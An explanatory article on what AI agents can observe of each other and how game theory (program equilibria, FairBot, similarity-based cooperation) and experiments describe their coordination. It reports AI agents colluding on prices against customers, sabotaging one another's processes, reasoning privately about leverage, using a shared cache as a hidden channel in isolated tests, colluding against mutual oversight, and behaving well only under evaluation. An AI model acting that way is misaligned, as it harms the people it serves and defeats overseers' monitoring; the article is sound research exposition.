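# Mutual Observability and Emergent Coordination among AI Agents

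## What can one AI agent observe of another?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Examples include a petrol station's pricing software and a chatbot that can write and run code. Agents increasingly share markets, code repositories and file stores, where they can often see what other agents do. Mutual observability means that each of two or more agents can see something of the others. Research on it draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments in which researchers vary what AI agents can see of each other and record what they do.

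An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy can be very simple: if the rival charges 5, charge 4. More often it is a neural network, a large calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training. A language-model agent is built around a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It starts from a prompt, which contains its instructions. The model writes a next step, and surrounding software carries it out with a tool, such as a web search or a file editor. The software then adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step. As the model reads that text, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, the activations, which the model uses to produce its next word.

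According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agents differ only in their context, their model and the software around the model. Two agents with the same model and prompt therefore start out nearly identical. People have no close equivalent to this, and it complicates almost every question about what agents do together.

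### From prices to activations

Agents mostly see each other's output, which is anything an agent leaves where others can see it. The simplest output is the result of an action. In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight competing sellers could see each other's prices on a public listings board. Messages carry more information. In another experiment, 45 agents posted to a shared forum while they searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects.

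Agents can coordinate through files they leave behind, even when none of them means to send a message. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for their notes, without telling them that the others existed or that the store was shared. In one run, two of the agents had to report the product of the same two numbers, but each could work out only one of them. Both checked the store and found it empty. One then saved its number, 34, and the other saved 39, each under the symbol the task used for it. When they checked again, each found and read the entry for the number it lacked, then submitted the product, 1,326. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, a term researchers first applied to termites building a nest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists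 shared documents, code repositories and task queues as everyday examples for language-model agents.

An agent's internal state, meaning the code, weights, activations or private reasoning that produce its behaviour, is harder to observe. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and software can pass that text to another model. Abrahamsson and colleagues passed it to a monitor, a second model that rated every step and noted whether the agent's reasoning referred to anyone else. Private reasoning can reveal what an agent would hide in its messages. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents in a setting where unconditional cooperation was the best course. It quotes OpenAI's o3 writing privately that one item "will be a great bargaining chip", and reports language of withholding and leverage in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts and in none of those of Google's Gemini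 2.5 Pro.

Agents in use today exchange only text, but researchers have tested whether one model can use another's activations. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave two copies of a small model the same passage, with the answer to a question blanked out of one copy's text. That copy answered about 20% of such questions correctly on its own, and about 57% when the researchers overwrote its activations at the blank with those of the copy that had read the full passage. The researchers had to specify exactly where to overwrite the activations, which a working agent would not know, and the transfer failed between models of different families. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports success across families using a trained translation between the models' caches (the stored record of text a model has already read), so the earlier failure may be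 due to the method.

Agents can also show each other their decision rules. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models write Python programs to play on their behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before the first move. A model's weights are also a decision rule, but nobody can read them like a program. An agent may also know how similar another agent is to itself without observing anything else about it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a model receives only a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player is to itself.

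| What one agent has of another | Example | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of actions | A rival's price on a listings board | Anthropic | The rule behind the price |
| Leftover files | The number 39 in a shared store | Abrahamsson and colleagues | Who wrote it, and whether it is right |
| Messages | A post on a forum of 45 agents | Anthropic | Whether the sender is truthful |
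| Written reasoning | A monitor model reading an agent's steps | Abrahamsson and colleagues | Whatever the agent worked out without writing it down |
| Activations | One copy's internal numbers, written into another copy | Deng and colleagues | Most of their use, if the two models differ |
| Code or weights | A rival's Python program, read before play | Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | For code, very little; for weights, any plain account of what the numbers do |
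| Knowledge of being copies | A similarity score | *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | The other's actual choice |

### Seeing, being seen, and knowing it

The monitor's observation of the agents in the arithmetic experiment was one-sided, since its ratings went into a separate record that the agents never saw. The two agents that each had half an answer observed each other by reading what the other had written. But the entries were unsigned, and neither agent could tell whether its own had been read.

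This falls well short of common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows the instructor will be late but thinks she is the only one who knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud to the class.

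Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people do. Suppose two diners at a table have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both already knew that someone was messy. At the first ring neither moves, because each thinks the cook may mean the other. Each then realizes that the other would have wiped her face if she had seen only clean ones, so her own must be messy, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could infer this, because a diner who saw only clean faces would have no reason to wipe her own. Among AI agents, a post on a forum that they all know the others read is much closer to the cook's announcement than an unsigned entry in a data store is.

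### What seeing a move can change

A game, in the theory's sense, consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (yours first):

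| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is always better for a player, who gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

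In a simple coordination game, two agents each choose a file format, A or B, for saving their work. Each gets 2 if the formats match and 0 if they do not. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either format expects a payoff of 1 whichever it picks.

If one player moves first while the other watches, the second player in the coordination game matches the first, and both get 2 every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player defects whatever it sees, because defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the first player cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defected. The first player can foresee this, so it defects and gets 1 rather than cooperating and getting 0. The outcome is the same as when neither player could see the other's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's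 *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) finds the same reasoning in David Hume, whose two farmers lose their harvests because whoever got help first would have no reason to return it.

The stag hunt lies in between. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and chooses hare. If the second hunter can see the first set off after the stag, the second gets 4 by following and 3 by hunting hare. The first hunter knows this and sets off. Observation removes the risk of hunting stag alone, which came from not knowing the other's move.

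Seeing each other's choices may not help, though, if both agents respond at the same time. Suppose the two agents in the file-format game have chosen A and B, and each sees the other's choice and switches to match it. Their choices still differ, and if they run on the same policy, this may keep happening. If each instead switches independently with probability one half, they have a one-half chance of matching on the next try.

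Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma more than a single observation of the other player does, because a player who has seen a defection can punish it later. If a partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever, steady cooperation has an expected payoff of 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance after each round that there will be another. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. In a single round, cooperation needs a partner whose move depends on yours, and programs that read each other's code can arrange this in what theorists call a program equilibrium.

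An agent may also have reason to cooperate with a copy of itself because the copy will probably make the same choice, but this is more disputed. Let p be the probability that the other player chooses as you do. If you cooperate, your expected payoff is 2p, and if you defect, it is 3 − 2p, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds three quarters. The objection is that your choice does not cause your copy's choice, and you gain 1 by defecting whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. Language models mostly act on the first, at least when they are given a similarity score: most of the nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Cooperation on this basis became much harder with more than two players.

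### Coordination, cooperation, collusion and dependence

Agents coordinate when their choices fit together because each choice depends on the others. The two agents that arrived at 1,326 coordinated without giving anything up. Cooperation also requires an agent to choose what benefits the group when a selfish choice would benefit that agent more. A fishing crew cooperates when it leaves fish in a shared lake so that the stock can recover.

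Collusion is cooperation at the expense of those the setting is meant to serve. Anthropic told each of its sellers to maximise its own profit, and the sellers cooperated on prices at their customers' expense. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny through the listings board when they had no channel at all.

Statistical dependence is weaker than any of these. Two agents' choices are dependent if knowing one helps to predict the other, which can happen even if neither agent has seen the other. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that the same model behaves in much the same way in the same situation. Matching choices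 are therefore poor evidence that copies of a model have coordinated. Agents that coordinate can also make different choices, as the pair in the arithmetic experiment did when they wrote different numbers under different names.

### How groups of agents go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and whether they have the same goal.

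Agents with the same goal can still choose incompatible actions, which is called miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this training. As in the file-format game, either rule works if everybody follows it, and a driver who sees the other pull left in time can do the same.

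Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others. The standard example is mutual defection. They cite a 2024 test of 15 language models that shared a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment, in which even the best model kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. In a test of later models, Anthropic had three copies of the same model translate one program, each into a different programming language and each unaware of the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began killing each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. Each agent could see the others' interference but not the reason for it. Some runs ended in a truce, often after agents left notes explaining themselves. With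 Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended this way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Collusion is the opposite problem to miscoordination, because the agents cooperate when nobody else wants them to. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. They also point out that several AI safety methods rely on one system checking another, and would fail if the two worked together. Colluding agents need the same visibility that prevents miscoordination, and they may get it through channels nobody thought to check. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used a shared software cache as a message board during OpenAI tests that should have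 kept them apart.

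## What does game theory predict when agents can read each other's code?

Players in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach cooperation by reading each other's decision rules, but not by watching each other's moves. This is because a rule can make one player's move depend on the other's. If my program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, you cannot defect and still count on my cooperation.

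Theorists study this situation as a program game. Two people, called principals, each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and usually its own, and then outputs a move in the underlying game. The principals get the payoffs for those moves. Neither principal can revise their program after seeing the other's, so submitting a program is a commitment.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither principal could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the best-known example is older. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein also described it in 1998.

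### Cooperating with exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two CliqueBots play, their code matches, so both cooperate and each principal gets 2. If you replace yours with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and you get 1 if your new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. No replacement earns more than 2, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, defecting was tempting because it didn't affect whether the other player cooperated, but here any change to your code makes the other program defect.

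Tennenholtz used the same device to prove a general result, known as a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach with independent strategies, provided each gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others choose their strategies to keep its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. The equilibrium programs play the intended strategies if they find the expected code in each other, and otherwise punish whoever submitted something else.

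The theorem covers unequal outcomes too. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates three-quarters of the time, their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25. Both exceed 1, so some pair of programs makes this an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of adding a comment, which doesn't change how the program behaves. The new program's code no longer matches the original's, so the two defect against each other. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of approved partners, but the list would cover only programs that its author had thought of. The principals would have to do most of the coordinating themselves before the game began.

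### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the result that FairBot cooperates with itself. Logicians can translate a statement about a program's output into a statement about whole numbers, so the search can use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The original FairBot is an idealisation because it has no limit on the length of proofs it considers. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

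FairBot handles simple opponents easily. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because the statement that this program will cooperate is false and so has no proof.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate. This result is much less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and neither has an instruction to go first. Both searches for a proof therefore seem bound to fail, which would leave both programs to defect. Critch reports that he and dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got the answer wrong when they first heard the question.

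The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence for every P, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. It can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof. If k is large enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

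This may still look circular, but the proof of Löb's theorem shows that it is not. Logicians can construct a self-referring sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L has a proof, P has a proof.
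2. If P has a proof, P is true. For the FairBots, this follows from their code.
3. Therefore, if L has a proof, P is true.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, P is true by step 3.

The argument does not assume that either program cooperates. Real programs can only search for proofs of limited length, and Critch proved a version of the theorem for that case. Two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates will both cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ. If the limits are too small for the proof, both defect.

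FairBot also cannot be exploited, as long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so it is never the lone cooperator with a payoff of 0. An opponent that defects against it therefore gets 1, and one that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots are thus a program equilibrium, which still holds if comments are added or the programming language is changed.

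The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. FairBot's mirror image is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of mutual defection, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) shows what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, a question that had been open since 2022. If you exchange "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, you get an equally long proof about the programs with their moves exchanged. A program and its mirror image must therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and gets 3, and the mirror image cooperates and gets 0. The team checked this and its other results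 in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

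To check its second condition against FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, which means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails. This requires assuming that the axioms of arithmetic do not contradict each other, which cannot be proved from those axioms. Barasz and colleagues add that assumption for this check alone. Duclaux and colleagues show that when both of PrudentBot's searches have the same length limit, whether two PrudentBots cooperate or defect depends on the unsolved problem of how long a proof must be to show that the system contains no short contradiction.

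### Simulating the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's code. But if two programs each simulate the other to copy its move, the simulations never end. Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and makes the same move.

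Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program cooperates at once 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time it runs player 2's program, which cooperates at once 5% of the time and otherwise runs player 1's program again, and so on. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is 0.95ⁿ × 0.05, and the expected number is 0.95/0.05 = 19. About one chain in 170 reaches 100 simulations or more. With probability 1, the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates at once, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore cooperate, and each gets 2.

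If player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 1's program still cooperates outright 5% of the time, giving player 2 a payoff of 3. The other 95% of the time, it simulates player 2's program and copies its defection, giving player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, well below the 2 it would have got by cooperating. If player 1's program cooperates outright with probability ε, the defector's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε, so defecting is better than cooperating only if ε is above one half. At ε = 0.05, defecting only some of the time also lowers player 2's payoff. Defecting with probability q adds q to its payoff, but player 1's program copies those defections with probability 1 − ε, which subtracts 2(1 − ε)q, for a net loss of 0.9q. Oesterheld gives a higher limit for ε, two-thirds, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 in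 his version of the game.

The same limit appears in the repeated game, where steady cooperation can be sustained if the chance of another round is at least one half. Cooper and colleagues treat the nested simulations as an imaginary repeated game in which each program responds to the other's move in the previous round, so the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the chance of another round. The simulating program is slightly less protected against defection than FairBot. Against a constant defector, it gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, because it sometimes cooperates without checking.

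Oesterheld also proved that FairBot and its simulating counterpart cooperate with each other despite their different designs. PrudentBot can cooperate with both if it tolerates a little uncertainty. The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires more than 95% certainty of defection in that test will itself defect. CliqueBot defects against all three.

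With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program has two others to simulate, so at ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 new simulations on average, each of these starts another 1.9, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below one half, the process has at most an ε/(1 − ε) chance of finishing, which here is about 5%.

A program could simulate only one of the other players, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody at once. It fails in games where the punishment has to fall on a particular player, because if player 2 defects in a simulation, the program running it cannot determine whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

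Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count sets the depth of simulation for everyone. Each program then runs the others on shortened copies of the sequence, so every simulation is closer to the end than the program that started it. Many of these simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite. They prove a folk theorem for this design with any number of players. Programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, even by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff.

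Programs cannot achieve some of these outcomes without shared random numbers. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, or a pirate can run off with 14 and leave those who cooperated with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a thief, so both honest pirates must react to a theft to deter it. Their programs can read all the code, but they use separate random numbers in their simulations, so one may detect a theft that the other misses. If the first pirate's program steals three-quarters of the time, that pirate gets at least 10.65 gold pieces on average, more than the fair share of 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on when programs halt, no programs that rely on simulation alone can sustain the equal split without shared randomness.

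### What if agents see only part of each other?

Few agents outside these models will reveal their full source code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one agent may be able to query another without seeing its weights, or may know only that both belong to the same model family. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief the program receives for each actual opponent. The model reduces to the original program game if the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, and to the ordinary game if the belief is the same for every opponent.

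In this setting, FairBot checks each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold that the paper calls its caution. At a caution of 0.8, FairBot cooperates if it sees an 85% chance of facing another FairBot and a 15% chance of facing a constant defector. If the opponent is the defector, FairBot gets 0, so it is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation.

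A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. The paper's main theorem about partial knowledge is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, leaving aside equilibria in which players choose programs at random.

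If each player can switch to a program that looks the same to the other but moves differently, their moves in any program equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Suppose player 1 switches to such a program to make the best reply to player 2's move. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move. The switch cannot raise player 1's payoff, because the original pair was an equilibrium, so player 1 must already have been making a best reply. The same applies to player 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. Cooperation is ruled out there even if only one player can deviate undetectably, since that player will defect and the other's best reply is to defect too.

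When agents know only that they run on the same model, they may not be able to detect a deviation. If an agent's owner can add an instruction to defect and the model name stays the same, the other agent can't detect the change. The argument for cooperating with a copy relied on the two copies probably making the same choice. In a program game, the players are the owners, who can each change one agent without changing the other.

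Testing an agent beforehand may not help either. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave well on every test input and defect on all others. Tests deter this only if the program cannot tell them from the real game, and they connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them. Simulation also works only if the program cannot recognise it, since otherwise the program could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

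### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much cooperation was possible among eight programs when each had only partial knowledge of its opponent. The eight included FairBot, its mirror image, programs that always cooperate, programs that always defect, and several that simulate their opponents against simple test programs. Each program received a belief about its opponent that gave more probability to programs similar to the actual one. In one set of experiments, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most of the eight. In the other, they counted as similar if few edits would turn one program's code structure into the other's.

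Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1. At 0.48, a program that began with eight equally likely opponents is about as uncertain as if there were three. The paper computes every equilibrium for each level of transparency and simulates populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Its payoffs are slightly harsher than the ones used here, with 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator.

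At each level of caution from 0.5 up, full cooperation became possible at a particular level of transparency and remained possible at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed when beliefs reflect behaviour | Transparency needed when beliefs reflect code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

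Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling.

At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations became fully cooperative. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. When the simulations also included two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular target, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell slightly, to 97.5%. One of these programs defects only against FairBot and cooperates even with constant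 defectors, which helps them thrive.

The sharp thresholds are less certain than the general trend. Two pairings among the eight programs depend on the same unsolved problem about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot, and the results above assume one answer to it. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but the more cautious programs no longer have a single threshold. As transparency rises, full cooperation becomes possible for them, then impossible, then possible again.

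Duclaux and colleagues argue that more cooperation can be bad when AI systems are supposed to check one another. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, then mutual cooperation is collusion. The designer of such a scheme would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Cooperating by similarity score

A single number can be enough for agents to cooperate if it depends on the right things. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each principal submits a policy, and each policy sees only a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

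In their simplest example, a policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both players always cooperate.

Suppose you lower your threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.25, so you cooperate only if your random number is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The other player cooperates if its number is at most 0.75, which happens three-quarters of the time. You gain 1 from defecting in half of all games, worth 0.5 on average, and lose 2 from the other's defections in a quarter of them, also worth 0.5. You end up no better off, so the pair of thresholds is an equilibrium, though only just. If mutual cooperation were worth more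 than 2, with the gain from defecting still 1, lowering your threshold would leave you worse off.

Each player can detect defection here because the number it sees changes when the other player lowers its threshold. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, language models mostly cooperated when told that the other player was identical to them, but they had no such safeguard. A similarity score can prevent defection only if it falls when one player changes its plans.

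Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference between policies, similarity scores can support any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, just as full access to code can. They also show that natural measures exclude many of the unfair outcomes. This second result requires a measure that treats both players alike and is lowest for exact copies, and scores that indicate a large difference must reveal little about the other player's policy. The game must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating gives the other player 2 and defecting gives oneself 1. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the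 other's policy.

### Why cooperation does not follow automatically

All of these results show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. If one program always defects, the other does best by defecting as well, even when it can read the first program's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the ordinary game survives in the program game if players do not randomise in it, whatever the programs can see of each other.

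Their simulated populations favoured cooperation, but they started with FairBot among the eight programs. Agents that have to learn conditional cooperation for themselves face a harder task. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating was itself a skill they had to learn. Each network saw a noisy measure of how much the two differed, and they took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. Cooperating only with similar policies benefits a network if the other player already does the same, but two untrained networks are very unlikely to discover this at the same time.

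Next, before training the networks against each other, the researchers trained each one to do well against exact copies of itself and against random networks. Partial cooperation then emerged in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. So cooperation can survive learning, but in these experiments it had to be trained in beforehand.

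Proof-based cooperation also depends on programs that someone can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Even for the short programs in their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found the proof searches too slow to run, so they proved what each program would do without running it. Size is another problem when two networks take each other's weights as input. At least one of them must read at least as many numbers as it has weights, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

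Anyone with a network's weights can simulate it without understanding how it works. But a language-model agent's decisions also depend on its prompt, its tools and everything else in its context, so a faithful simulation has to include these too, and the agent's owner could change any of them. The theory applies most directly when agents act through short programs that both sides can read in full, as in the open-source games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models play.

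## What do language models do when they can read each other's strategies?

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each of the 21 entries played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other, after receiving its opponent's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) reports that the top three entries ignored the code and chose their moves at random. They were partly lucky, since when a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner fell to third on average, behind two programs that had defected against nearly everybody. Some entrants had written elaborate programs to simulate or trick other elaborate programs, but most entries were simple. Commenters attributed this to the difficulty of the task and the little time people had spent on it.

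A language model can predict what a program will do without running it or proving anything about it. The prediction may be wrong, but adding a comment or renaming a variable is unlikely to change it.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models understand such programs. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and disguised the programs' names because these might have given the answer away. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 12 models, was right 88.0% of the time, and 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced nearly every name in the code. Other models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original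 code. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

This is easier than deciding whether to trust a program. A correct answer requires predicting that the program cooperates with a cooperator, but not whether the program would punish a defector.

Agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote programs that played against each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, each agent saw the one its opponent had used in the previous match. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Some agents were told to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent where that helped.

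GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead its reader. Agents told only to maximise their score mixed defence with exploitation. All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

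The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents instead read the code between matches and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. Only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if nobody sees any code. Because the code was visible in every match, the experiment cannot show how much of the cooperation depended on reading it.

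The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The programs became more complex in this game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each possible move, predicted a greedy reply from the opponent, and chose the move with the best resulting score.

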